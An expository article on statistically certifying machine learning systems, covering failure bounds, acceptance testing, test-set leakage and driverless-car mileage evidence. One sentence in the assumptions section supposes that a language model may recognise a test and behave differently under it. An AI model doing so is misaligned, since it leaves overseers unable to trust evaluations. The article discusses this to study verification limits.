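# Statistical verification of trustworthy machine learning systems

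## What a statistical certificate claims and what it assumes

Statistical verification of a machine learning system means running the system on a sample of cases, counting how often it fails, and using that count to compute a limit on how often it will fail in use. Engineers use it because the older way of showing that software is correct is to prove mathematically that the program meets its specification, and most learned systems have no specification. A line or two of logic can state that a sorting program must return the same items in ascending order, but nobody has written down in logic which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Developers train a network on labelled photographs because they lack such a definition.

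Statistical verification produces a statistical certificate, which is a statement that a failure measure lies below a specified limit, with a specified confidence and under specified assumptions. For example, a certificate might read "this classifier errs on fewer than 1 in 100 of the photographs its users send, with 95 percent confidence, if the test photographs were a random sample of theirs". The "if" clause is easy to drop when repeating the result, but the number means little without it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops certificates for AI agents working through multi-step tasks, lists its assumptions next to its results. It also presents its reanalysis of a published evaluation as a conditional calculation and gives no verdict on the systems evaluated.

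### Properties that somebody can count

Trustworthiness covers many properties besides correctness. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) starts with those that researchers already wanted of ordinary computing, such as reliability, safety and privacy, and adds others for AI, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and transparency. A certificate can address only the properties that can be expressed as a count or a rate.

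Accuracy failures are easy to define because they are wrong answers. Robustness concerns how much the output depends on small changes to the input. Testers can count robustness failures once they specify which changes to consider, such as numerical disturbances up to a certain size, or rotating and darkening an image. A failure is then an input whose answer changes under one of these changes. Safety has to be tested one harm at a time, because a tester can count specific harms such as collisions or overdoses, but the list of possible harms is open-ended.

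A single loan decision can't show that a lender wrongly refuses more women than men, so fairness has to be measured as a gap between two rates, each with its own sampling error. Wing also points out that there are many reasonable formal definitions of fairness and that some are incompatible, so a system can pass one and fail another. She thinks transparency and ethics may never have formal definitions, in which case there would be no defined quantity for sampling to bound.

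### Proof for every input, or a rate over the inputs in use

A formal proof covers all inputs. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, contrast proof with sampling using the failure set, the inputs on which a program violates the property of interest. A proof can establish that this set is empty, while sampling can estimate its probability.

Whether a system can fail and how often it fails are separate questions. Suppose, in their example, that automated testing of an aircraft's terrain warning system finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and nearby ground for which the alarm sounds too late. The failure set is then not empty, so the system cannot be proved correct. But the finding does not show how often a fleet meets that combination, which a certification authority with a numerical threshold needs to know. Conversely, a very small failure rate does not rule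 out a fault that will one day kill someone.

Proof and sampling also have different weaknesses. Ray and Thakkar describe a small monitoring program that is always right on inputs below 50 but may be wrong on inputs of 50 or more. Under the distribution they assume, these larger inputs have a probability of about 0.0057, so only about one random run in 176 reaches the branch that may be wrong. A prover can settle the first branch in one step but can stall on the second if the condition there lies outside the logic it handles. Sampling doesn't have this limit, but nearly every run tests the branch that is always right. Ray and Thakkar's tool proves what it can and samples the rest. For neural networks, the part that can be proved is small, because the available methods limit either the number of neurons or the number of input dimensions that may vary (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023,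 *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*).

Written out, a proof establishes that N(x) = f(x) for every input x, where N(x) is the system's answer and f(x) the correct one. For the statistical claim we need one more ingredient, the operational distribution, which assigns to each input x the probability O(x) that the system meets it in use. The failure probability is then

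p = Σ O(x) · 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)]

where the sum runs over all inputs and the bracketed term is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. In words: the chance that the system fails on one case drawn at random from its conditions of use. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) reaches the same quantity as a long-run frequency, the share of wrong responses in an endless sequence of random inputs.

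Machine learning researchers call this sum the average 0-1 error. Bensalem and colleagues note that it equals the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. A test score and a safety engineer's reliability figure therefore estimate the same number, provided that the average is taken over the operational distribution and every wrong answer counts as a failure. A safety claim usually needs a narrower definition of failure, because the 0-1 error treats mistaking a van for a lorry the same as missing a cyclist.

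### The bound from a clean test

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. It handles one case correctly with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now a tester runs n cases and sees no failure, a zero-failure result. Which values of p are still tenable? The usual rule is to discard every p under which so clean a run would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value left solves

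(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations without deaths or even complications. By this rule, a hundred operations without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate of 3 percent.

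Other confidence levels only change the constant. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies learned by trial and error, reports that about 45 clean episodes are enough for a 5 percent limit at 90 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the exact formula gives these sample sizes.

| Limit on the failure probability | Cases needed, with no failure among them |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
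| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the first four figures to judge safety tests of language models, and Ray and Thakkar give the last. A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. A different formula cannot reduce that number, because a system exactly at the limit would complete that many tests without a failure one time in twenty.

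The table also doesn't show how often a zero-failure test rejects good systems. A system with a true failure probability of 1 in 200, half the limit of 1 in 100, gets through 299 cases without a failure only about 22 percent of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a failure probability about 28 times lower than the limit. A tester who expects a few failures should therefore plan a larger sample and allow for them.

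The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to k failures. It is the largest p under which k or fewer failures would have had at least a 5 percent chance. Allowing one failure raises the 299 cases in the first row to 473. The interval in most beginners' textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is no substitute. The MIT course notes *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) show that it shrinks to the single point zero when there are no failures, as if the test had shown that the system never fails. Even with a true rate of one half and 40 trials, the textbook interval contains the true rate 91.9 percent of the time instead of the nominal 95.

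The same notes prove that the coverage of Clopper-Pearson intervals never falls below the stated level. It exceeds that level, so the intervals are somewhat wider than necessary. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators still insist on exact intervals. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, wanted researchers to routinely report classification results with the one-sided version, under the name "test set bound".

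The factor 3 belongs to a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided interval splits the risk, and at zero failures its upper end is about 3.7/n. The tester has to choose between the two before seeing the data, because using two-sided intervals in general but switching to the smaller one-sided limit when no failures occur can make the procedure right less often than the stated confidence level. In the MIT notes' example of 20 trials at 99 percent confidence, switching lowers the upper limit from 0.233 to 0.206, and for some values of p the procedure is then right less than 98.8 percent of the time.

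Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a looser bound that applies more widely. It covers the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1, including partial credit, such as the share of a tumour that a program outlines correctly. After n cases, with confidence 1 − δ, the true average loss lies below the observed average plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The bound is especially loose when failures are rare, because it must also hold for scores as variable as a coin toss, and rare failures vary much less than that. At 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's limit after 299 clean cases is 7.1 percent, while the exact limit is 1 percent. Hoeffding's limit reaches 1 percent only after nearly 15,000 clean cases.

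None of these formulas depends on the system's internals or the shape of the operational distribution. They give a distribution-free guarantee from black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, so 299 cases support the same claim for a ten-line program as for a network with billions of weights. The guarantee's validity therefore depends entirely on how the tester obtained the cases.

### What 95 percent confidence means

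Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, described limits that give a correct prediction in a specified percentage of cases over repeated samples. A 95 percent confidence level is thus a property of the procedure, not the probability that the particular system being tested is safe, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems against a limit of 1 failure in 100, using 299 cases for each. Ten of the systems never fail. The other 990 fail 1.1 percent of the time, a little over the limit. All ten perfect systems pass, and so do about 36 of the others, by luck. Those false certificates went to about 3.6 percent of the systems tested, which is within the 5 percent that the procedure allows. But about 36 of the 46 certified systems exceed the limit.

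To say how probable it is that a given certified system meets the limit, one needs to know, or at least have a view on, the mix of systems the laboratory received. Bayesian statistics expresses that view as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the test. The choice of prior matters a lot for zero-failure results because the data provide so little information. A flat prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, again gives a 95 percent limit of about 3/n. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, gives about 1.9/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) write in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that "It is better to be candid than conservative", and they take conflicts of this sort as a reason to put real background knowledge into the prior instead of pretending to have none.

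That is good advice for someone making their own decision. It is harder to follow when a developer has to convince a regulator, because the developer's prior, even if candid, will tend to be more favorable to the system than the regulator's. A confidence bound answers a less interesting question, but it appeals in certification largely because it doesn't require the two to agree on a prior.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

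The derivation used a single p throughout, so it assumed a fixed system, but learned systems seldom stay fixed. Bensalem and colleagues describe the engineering of these systems as iterative and aimed at continuous improvement. Strictly speaking, each retrained version is a new system with a new p and no test record.

It also assumed that the tester settled the claim, the limit and the number of cases before looking at any results. But developers of learned systems test, adjust and test again. If a team builds twenty versions that each fail exactly 1 time in 100 and tests each on its own 299 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes all its cases is about 64 percent. Stopping a test when the results look good also raises the chance of wrongly certifying a system. *CORE-RL* recommends enlarging the sample only while certification still looks feasible, which saves effort, but as Ray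 and Thakkar explain, a classical interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. An adaptive schedule needs a confidence sequence, which is a set of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct simultaneously with the stated confidence. These intervals are wider than classical ones.

The cases must also be independent draws from the operational distribution. Data for learned systems tend to come in clusters, such as frames from the same video, scans from the same hospital, or prompts reworded from the same template. Three hundred near-copies carry much less information than three hundred unrelated cases. Some guarantees need only a weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that reordering the test and future cases would not change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since each card dealt changes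 what remains. Neither condition holds if future cases differ systematically from the test cases.

Such a difference between the distribution that the tester sampled and the operational distribution goes by the name of distribution shift, and it needs no change in the system at all. Imagine a road-sign reader that fails on 1 in 1,000 images by day and 2 in 100 by night. On a test set with 5 percent night images its failure probability is about 2 in 1,000. A haulage firm that drives half its hours in the dark will see about 1 in 100. (The example also shows what an average guarantee leaves open. The test figure was correct for the mixture and wrong by a factor of ten for the night.)

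If the tester knows how common each class is in the test and in use, reweighting the results class by class corrects for the difference. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes doing this for the conditions under which an AI system is meant to work, though it acknowledges that modelling how often each condition occurs seems unmanageable at first sight. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking test and use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on failures in use, because the failures could all fall in a region that is very rare in the test but accounts for almost all use.

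One can check the linking assumption only in part. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with microcredit trials in seven countries, where all the studies are in the past but the decision about where to lend is in the future. Wing sees a circularity here, since the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. She suggests checking them with separate statistical methods, which helps only with data that have already arrived.

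Counting failures also requires a correct label for each case. For many tasks given to learned systems, the label is itself a judgement, and Bensalem and colleagues mention images that people label differently. A failure bound of 1 in 1,000 means little if the labels are wrong more often than that, and the count misses any mistakes that the annotators and the model share.

Finally, the certificate assumes that being tested does not change how the system behaves. Inspecting a steel bolt does not change its strength, but a language model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. If it does, the cases without failures show only how it behaves under test.

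## Acceptance testing of a trained model on freshly drawn cases

The easiest system to certify is a model that does one job, such as picking out scratched metal parts, and that nobody changes after its test. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) proposed a procedure for this situation in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. Doms works at TÜV Austria, a company that inspects and certifies technical products. They complained that the draft EU AI Act required extensive documentation but set no testable level of quality.

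Nessler and his co-authors compare a learned model to a kitchen knife that its maker has tried on apples, broccoli and watermelons, but that then fails to cut one variety of apple. Knowing that the knife is "for vegetables" doesn't help the buyer much. The buyer would like to know how likely the knife is to fail while someone cooks a meal in a private household in Europe, and the answer might well be different for a restaurant kitchen. To get such a probability for a model, they require a written procedure for drawing one random case, a minimum performance derived from a risk analysis, and a statistical test on independent cases drawn after training.

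The written procedure stands in for the operational distribution by describing how somebody could gather one case at a time, including the camera, the lighting, the region and the people concerned. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on TÜV Austria's audit catalogue, uses a scratch detector to show why the procedure has to include the sampling rule. Suppose 80 percent of the painted parts are blue and the rest red. If inspectors pick parts at random from production, a detector can reach 80 percent accuracy by being right on every blue part and wrong on every red one. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, 80 percent accuracy means that the detector is right on at least 60 percent of the red parts. Either rule is acceptable, but a buyer has to know which one the tester used to interpret the figure.

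The minimum performance comes from asking how much harm is tolerable. In ordinary engineering, risk analysts usually take the likelihood of each hazard as given. Nessler and his co-authors turn it into a target that the model has to meet. Say a factory paints 50,000 parts a month, 4 percent of them come out scratched, and its customers will put up with 40 scratched parts a month. The detector may then miss 40 out of 2,000, which is 2 percent. (This limit concerns scratched parts only, so a test on 1,000 of them means going through about 25,000 parts to find them. False alarms need a limit of their own.)

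### Twelve errors in a thousand

Suppose the inspectors have their 1,000 scratched parts and want 95 percent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 2 percent. Under the exact binomial test, the detector passes if it misses at most 12 of the parts, or 1.2 percent. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 2 percent would miss 12 or fewer about 3.8 percent of the time. Allowing 13 misses would raise that chance to 6.4 percent, above the permitted 5 percent.

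| True error rate | Chance of passing with 1,000 cases (at most 12 errors) | Chance of passing with 2,000 cases (at most 29 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 79% | 98% |
| 1.5% | 27% | 48% |
| 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

This table shows two risks. The public bears the risk that a model at or above the limit passes, and the 95 percent confidence level caps that risk at 5 percent. The confidence level does not cap the developer's risk that an acceptable model fails. On 1,000 cases, a model with a true error of 1 percent, half the limit, fails about one time in five, and a model with a true error of 1.5 percent, still within the limit, fails nearly three times in four.

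Schweighofer and colleagues point out that lowering one of these risks raises the other. This holds for a fixed number of cases, but adding cases lowers the developer's risk without raising the public's. Doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts the chance that a model with 1 percent true error fails the test from 21 percent to about 2 percent. The developer can also build a better model. With 1,000 cases, a model with about 0.77 percent true error has a 5 percent chance of failing. I think it's reasonable to leave that choice to the developer, who pays for both.

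In the white paper's worked example, the requirement is 90 percent accuracy, and the model gets 94 percent of the test cases right. That result fails with 100 cases (p = 0.117) and passes with 200 (p = 0.032). But a model whose true accuracy is 94 percent would pass the 200-case test only about 58 percent of the time.

Most systems have several requirements, perhaps one for each type of defect. Schweighofer and colleagues want the tester to control the chance of any false pass across the whole family of tests, for instance by dividing the 5 percent among them (the Bonferroni correction). This is stricter than necessary if the certificate requires a pass on every test. A model that violates one requirement must then pass the test for that requirement to be certified, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent even without the correction, however many other tests there are. The correction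 is needed when the tester certifies each property separately or allows repeat attempts. The developer's risk, however, grows with the number of tests. A model with an independent 80 percent chance of passing each of ten tests passes them all only 11 percent of the time.

### What TÜV Austria has certified

TÜV Austria sells a certificate called TRUSTED AI that is built around this procedure. According to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution*, the certificate covers only supervised learning, meaning models trained on examples with known answers, and involves a yearly monitoring audit and re-certification after three years. The scheme started with applications of low to medium risk. In JKU Linz's *Putting Artificial Intelligence to the Test*, the company's chief executive, Stefan Haas, spoke of initial projects mainly in industry, with some in the consumer sector. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026),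 a September press release, promoted the certificate as already available to companies.

It is harder to establish which products have passed. Schweighofer and colleagues mention several audits of AI systems in production but name no certificate holder. They also say that the scheme is not accredited and does not replace the assessment that EU law requires. There is a working procedure and some experience with it, but no public list of the limits met and the cases tested that an outsider could check.

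Auditors met developers who had trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant to sell it across Europe. Others had used test sets that were too small, simulated operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them, or put frames from the same video into both the training and the test data.

### Why the cases have to be new

Nessler and colleagues argue against running every candidate on one excellent fixed test set, although this would be much cheaper. They call the idea a fallacy carried over from research benchmarks. Researchers use a fixed test set to compare training methods under equal conditions, whereas a certifier wants to know whether one particular model works in the world. Once a commercially valuable certificate depends on a fixed set, nobody can rule out that information about the set reaches training. Nessler and colleagues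 count what the engineers know about the set as such information.

Leakage can be accidental. Schweighofer and colleagues describe an early version of a well-known pneumonia detector. Its developers had 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and split the images at random, so the same patients appeared on both sides of the split. The model could therefore use features of the patient instead of signs of the disease. When the developers later kept each patient on one side, performance dropped.

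The binomial bound assumes that the model does not depend on the test cases, and reusing a test set can break this assumption. With a failure-rate limit of 1 percent and no failures allowed, testing a single model takes 299 cases. If a developer names twenty models in advance, the tester can run all of them on one set, provided each has at most a 0.25 percent chance of passing when its true failure rate exceeds the limit. That takes 597 clean cases, only about twice as many. The same 597 suffice if the developer submits the twenty models one at a time, each after the previous one fails, and learns only that it failed, because the developer could have planned all twenty beforehand.

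Once the tester reports scores, a developer can use them to raise the test score without improving the model. Consider a yes-or-no task whose answers are coin tosses, so that no model can do better than 50 percent on new cases. If a developer submits 200 files of random guesses for the same 1,000 test cases, reverses the answers in every file that scores below half, and takes a majority vote, the combined file will score about 64 percent on that test set. With 1,000 submissions it will score about 79 percent, but its accuracy on new cases will still be 50 percent. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards.

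*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a remedy in which the developer never sees the test set and can only ask how well a model does on it. A program compares the model's average score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test cases. If they disagree, it returns the test score with random noise added. It can do this only a limited number of times before the test set has to be replaced. This works well for broad comparisons, but the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the error one tolerates. Accuracy to within half a percentage point takes at least tens of thousands of cases, so for a 2 percent limit it is usually simpler to draw 1,000 new cases.

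*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure how much harm test set reuse has done in practice. Researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for years. The team collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and improvements on the old images came with larger improvements on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting the old test set, the later models should have shown smaller gains on new images. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

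Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then traced most of the drop to how the new images were selected, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Both sets relied on the share of annotators who agreed that an image matched its label, which is a noisy measure when each image has few annotators. Correcting for this reduced a drop of 11.7 points to about 3.6. The history is fairly reassuring about test-set reuse among researchers, who mostly weren't trying to beat the test set. It is less reassuring for a certifier, whose customers would have a financial interest in passing. The selection problem is also rather worrying for anyone who relies on a written sampling procedure.

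### A thousand cases that are really a hundred

New cases can still be too similar to one another. Suppose the 1,000 scratched parts come in 100 batches of ten, because a worn tool scratches ten parts in a row in the same way, and the detector either catches all ten or misses all ten. A detector with a true miss rate of 2 percent passes if it misses at most one batch, since that is only ten errors. The chance of this is about 40 percent, so the public's risk is ten times what the binomial calculation gave.

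Survey statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. With n cases in clusters of m, and a correlation ρ between the results in a cluster, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With ρ at one half, the 1,000 parts are worth about 182. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the same correction to tests of language models, where several questions often refer to one passage of text. On some popular tests the corrected standard error was more than three times the naive one, which means that the questions carried less than a ninth of the information their number suggested.

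These standard errors rely on the bell-curve approximation, which is poor when there are few clusters or few failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the factory, it is safer to take one part from each batch and use the exact bound, which requires 1,000 batches.

### Could the training data certify the model?

All this collecting seems wasteful when the developer already has perhaps a million labelled training examples. The trouble is that training picked the model because it did well on those examples. One can correct for the choice in the same way as for the twenty models above, by making the bound hold for every model that training could have produced. If there are H possible models and n training examples, then with confidence 1 − δ

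true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For twenty models, ln H is about 3. A network with 10 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 320 million possible settings, so ln H is about 222 million. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the square root is about 9.3, and the upper bound on the error rate is 930 percent. Getting the bound under 100 percent would require about eleven training examples per parameter.

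More refined counting of this sort won't make the bound useful, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks reached zero training error, but their error on new images was the same as random guessing would give. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error must also hold in that case, so it can't give a useful guarantee for the same network trained on real labels.

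PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by taking into account which model training found. Before seeing the data, the analyst assigns probabilities to the possible models (the prior). The further training moves from this prior, the looser the bound becomes. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained an upper bound of about 16 percent on the error of a network with randomised weights on a two-class version of a handwritten-digit task. The network's error on test images was about 3 percent. This was progress, since earlier bounds were too loose to be meaningful, but the bound is still too loose to certify a product.

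Compression bounds are a special case in which the prior favours models with short descriptions. If the trained model can be written in C bits, C · ln 2 replaces ln H in the formula. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, by restricting training so that the trained model compressed well. For a small GPT-2 model, the upper bound on the error rate of its first guess at the next token was about 96 percent, a little better than random guessing. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues treated single tokens instead of whole documents as the data, and got meaningful bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. These bounds apply to how well a model predicts the next token in contexts like those of its training text, not to whether its answers are correct.

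A held-out test needs far fewer examples than a bound computed from training data. With 1.28 million training examples, even the sharper bound for models that make no training errors certifies an error rate of at most 1 percent only if the model fits into about 2.3 kilobytes. A held-out test certifies the same limit for a model of any size that makes no errors on 299 fresh cases.

The bounds also assume that the training examples are random draws from the operational distribution, and good developers often deliberately depart from it. This would be a problem even if the bounds were tight. Nessler and colleagues defend the freedom to add rare cases, invent artificial ones and reweight the rest, arguing that only the finished model's behaviour matters. They reject rules requiring "representative" training data for the same reason. Training-data bounds are valuable for explaining why large networks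 generalise at all, and perhaps when labelled cases are so scarce that none can be set aside for testing. For acceptance testing, it makes more sense to reserve part of the budget for fresh cases.

### Certifying the training method

Luo and Barber (2024) show in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that data can do little to help a developer who retrains every month certify the training method once, rather than test each new model. They distinguish the error of one trained model from the average error of the models an algorithm produces from n random training examples. A single model's error is easy to test with held-out cases. For the average error, they consider any test that can run the algorithm any number of times, on real or made-up data, but can't analyse its code.

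Suppose such a test wrongly approves a bad algorithm with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and the data distribution. Let τ be the error limit, R the algorithm's true average error, R_max the worst error that any model could have, and N the number of labelled examples available. Then, apart from a small correction to τ that vanishes when N is large, the chance of approving a good algorithm is at most

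α · (1 + (τ − R) / (R_max − τ))^(N/n)

Because of the exponent, the test needs far more data than one training run uses. Suppose the limit is 2 percent, the confidence level is 95 percent, R_max is 1, and the algorithm always produces perfect models. If the developer has ten times as much data as one training run uses, the test approves the algorithm at most 6 percent of the time, hardly more than the 5 percent allowed for a bad one. Approving it every time requires about 149 times as much data as one training run uses, so a method that trains on 100,000 examples would need about 15 million.

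A zero-failure test for a 2 percent limit also needs 149 clean cases. In effect, each training run supplies one case. Luo and Barber prove that a simple test comes close to the best possible. It consists of splitting the data into separate batches, training a model on each, trying each model on a single new example, and counting the errors. Cross-validation, which reuses the same data in many overlapping training runs, can't do substantially better without further assumptions.

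The natural assumption to add is stability, meaning that removing one training example barely changes the model's performance. This helps only if the stability is very strong, because then all the trained models perform almost alike and testing one of them is enough. With weaker stability, the limit is the same as with none. The result does not rule out learning more by analysing the algorithm mathematically, but this is rarely possible for large networks.

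So each retrained model needs its own test. This is feasible because a test takes perhaps 1,000 new cases rather than 149 training sets, but the analysis has to account for repeated attempts. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the chance of ever approving a bad version at 5 percent. In fixed-sequence testing, every version is tested at the full 5 percent level, and the series ends at the first failure. This is harsh on developers. If each version has a true error of 1 percent and takes the 12-error test, only about 31 percent of developers will pass five tests in a row.

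The fallback procedure divides the 5 percent among the planned versions and, when a version passes, adds its share to the next version's. With five versions at 1 percent each, the first may make at most 9 errors in 1,000. If it passes, the second is tested at 2 percent and may make 10. If the second fails, that 2 percent is lost, and the third is tested at 1 percent with at most 9 errors. A failure no longer ends the series, but the early versions face a stricter test. Both methods need new cases for every version if the developer learns from earlier results, because adjusting the level does not correct for leakage.

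### Does an open environment have a distribution?

The main objection to the proposal is that there may be no defined population to draw cases from. On a production line, an inspector can pick every fiftieth part that passes the camera. But nobody has a list of all the street scenes or patients that a system will have to handle, let alone their probabilities, so "a random case" may have no definite meaning.

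Nessler and colleagues grant that no formula can define such a distribution for a realistic application, but they consider a clear written procedure sufficient. Informed people outside the development team must understand the procedure in the same way and be able, at least in theory, to gather cases by it. Schweighofer and colleagues add a standard from product liability law, under which the true domain is what the average informed user would take the description to mean.

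This is a good answer to the complaint that the distribution can't be written down, and it makes the developer say where the system is supposed to work. But two teams following the same text might not draw the same kind of cases. The ImageNet team had a published procedure, expert knowledge and every reason to follow the procedure faithfully, yet error rates on the images it collected were more than ten points higher. A much smaller discrepancy would ruin a test against a 2 percent limit.

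Two independent teams could each draw cases and compare the error rates, but with 1,000 cases each and a true error of about 1 percent, they would reliably detect only differences of well over a percentage point. Schweighofer and colleagues also bound the increase in the error rate. If the correct answers stay the same, the increase is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of inputs. A distance of 0.01 could raise the error rate from 2 percent to 3 percent. But for photographs, measuring that distance to within 0.01 is harder than drawing new cases and counting the errors.

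The proposal therefore works best where the operator controls the inputs or can record them, as in a factory, and less well in more open environments. The paper acknowledges this limit for chatbots, arguing that one can sample typical first questions and test the answers, but that users who dislike an answer rephrase the question until they get what they want. Those users are then searching for particular outputs, so an error rate on randomly drawn prompts doesn't predict what they will find.

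## Driverless cars and the evidence of miles driven

Every scene a car meets in service is a draw from its operational distribution, so testers don't need a list of street scenes to sample from. The obvious way to test a driverless car is therefore to drive it and count crashes per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles this would take.

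They started from the human record. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a separate trial with a failure probability of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the zero-failure bound gives the number of death-free miles needed for 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no worse than that:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

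A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test.

Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than bounding it. The uncertainty in a count of x rare events is about √x, so the relative uncertainty is 1/√x, which depends on how many deaths occur. Getting within 20 percent of the true rate at 95 percent confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

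Showing a modest improvement over human drivers is harder still. If the fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, there is only an even chance of demonstrating this after 5 billion miles, and an 80 percent chance after 11 billion. For a 5 percent improvement, an 80 percent chance takes 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing the same improvements in injury rates takes much less driving.

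| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failure in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20 percent better than people (80 percent chance of showing it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. That still seems right, but the fleets have grown well beyond a hundred cars. Companies accumulated most of the miles now on record by carrying paying passengers, which they began doing before they had this evidence.

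### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes its cars have had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

Waymo computes the intervals for its crash rates with the exact Poisson method, the counterpart of Clopper-Pearson for events spread over distance. It computes the intervals for its percentage reductions with a Clopper-Pearson method. The ranges in the last column come from applying the Poisson method to Waymo's counts and treating the human rate as known.

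| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. RAND's large mileage estimates were based on a 20 percent improvement, and an 80 percent reduction in crashes can be demonstrated in far fewer miles. The count of three serious crashes may be slightly low, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. But even if the true number were six, the reduction would be about 90 percent.

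Deaths are a different matter. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Waymo staff, give a national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024. At that rate, people would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Had Waymo's cars been in no fatal crash at all, the 95 percent upper limit on their rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, barely below the national figure. A single fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.75. (The national rate is only a rough yardstick, since it includes rural roads and freeways and counts people instead of crashes.)

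Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for one. If its true death rate were 80 percent below the national rate, it would need about 525 million miles to have an 87 percent chance of showing that its rate is any lower. For now, it cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but people caused all of these crashes, so they don't include any kind that only a driverless car would cause.

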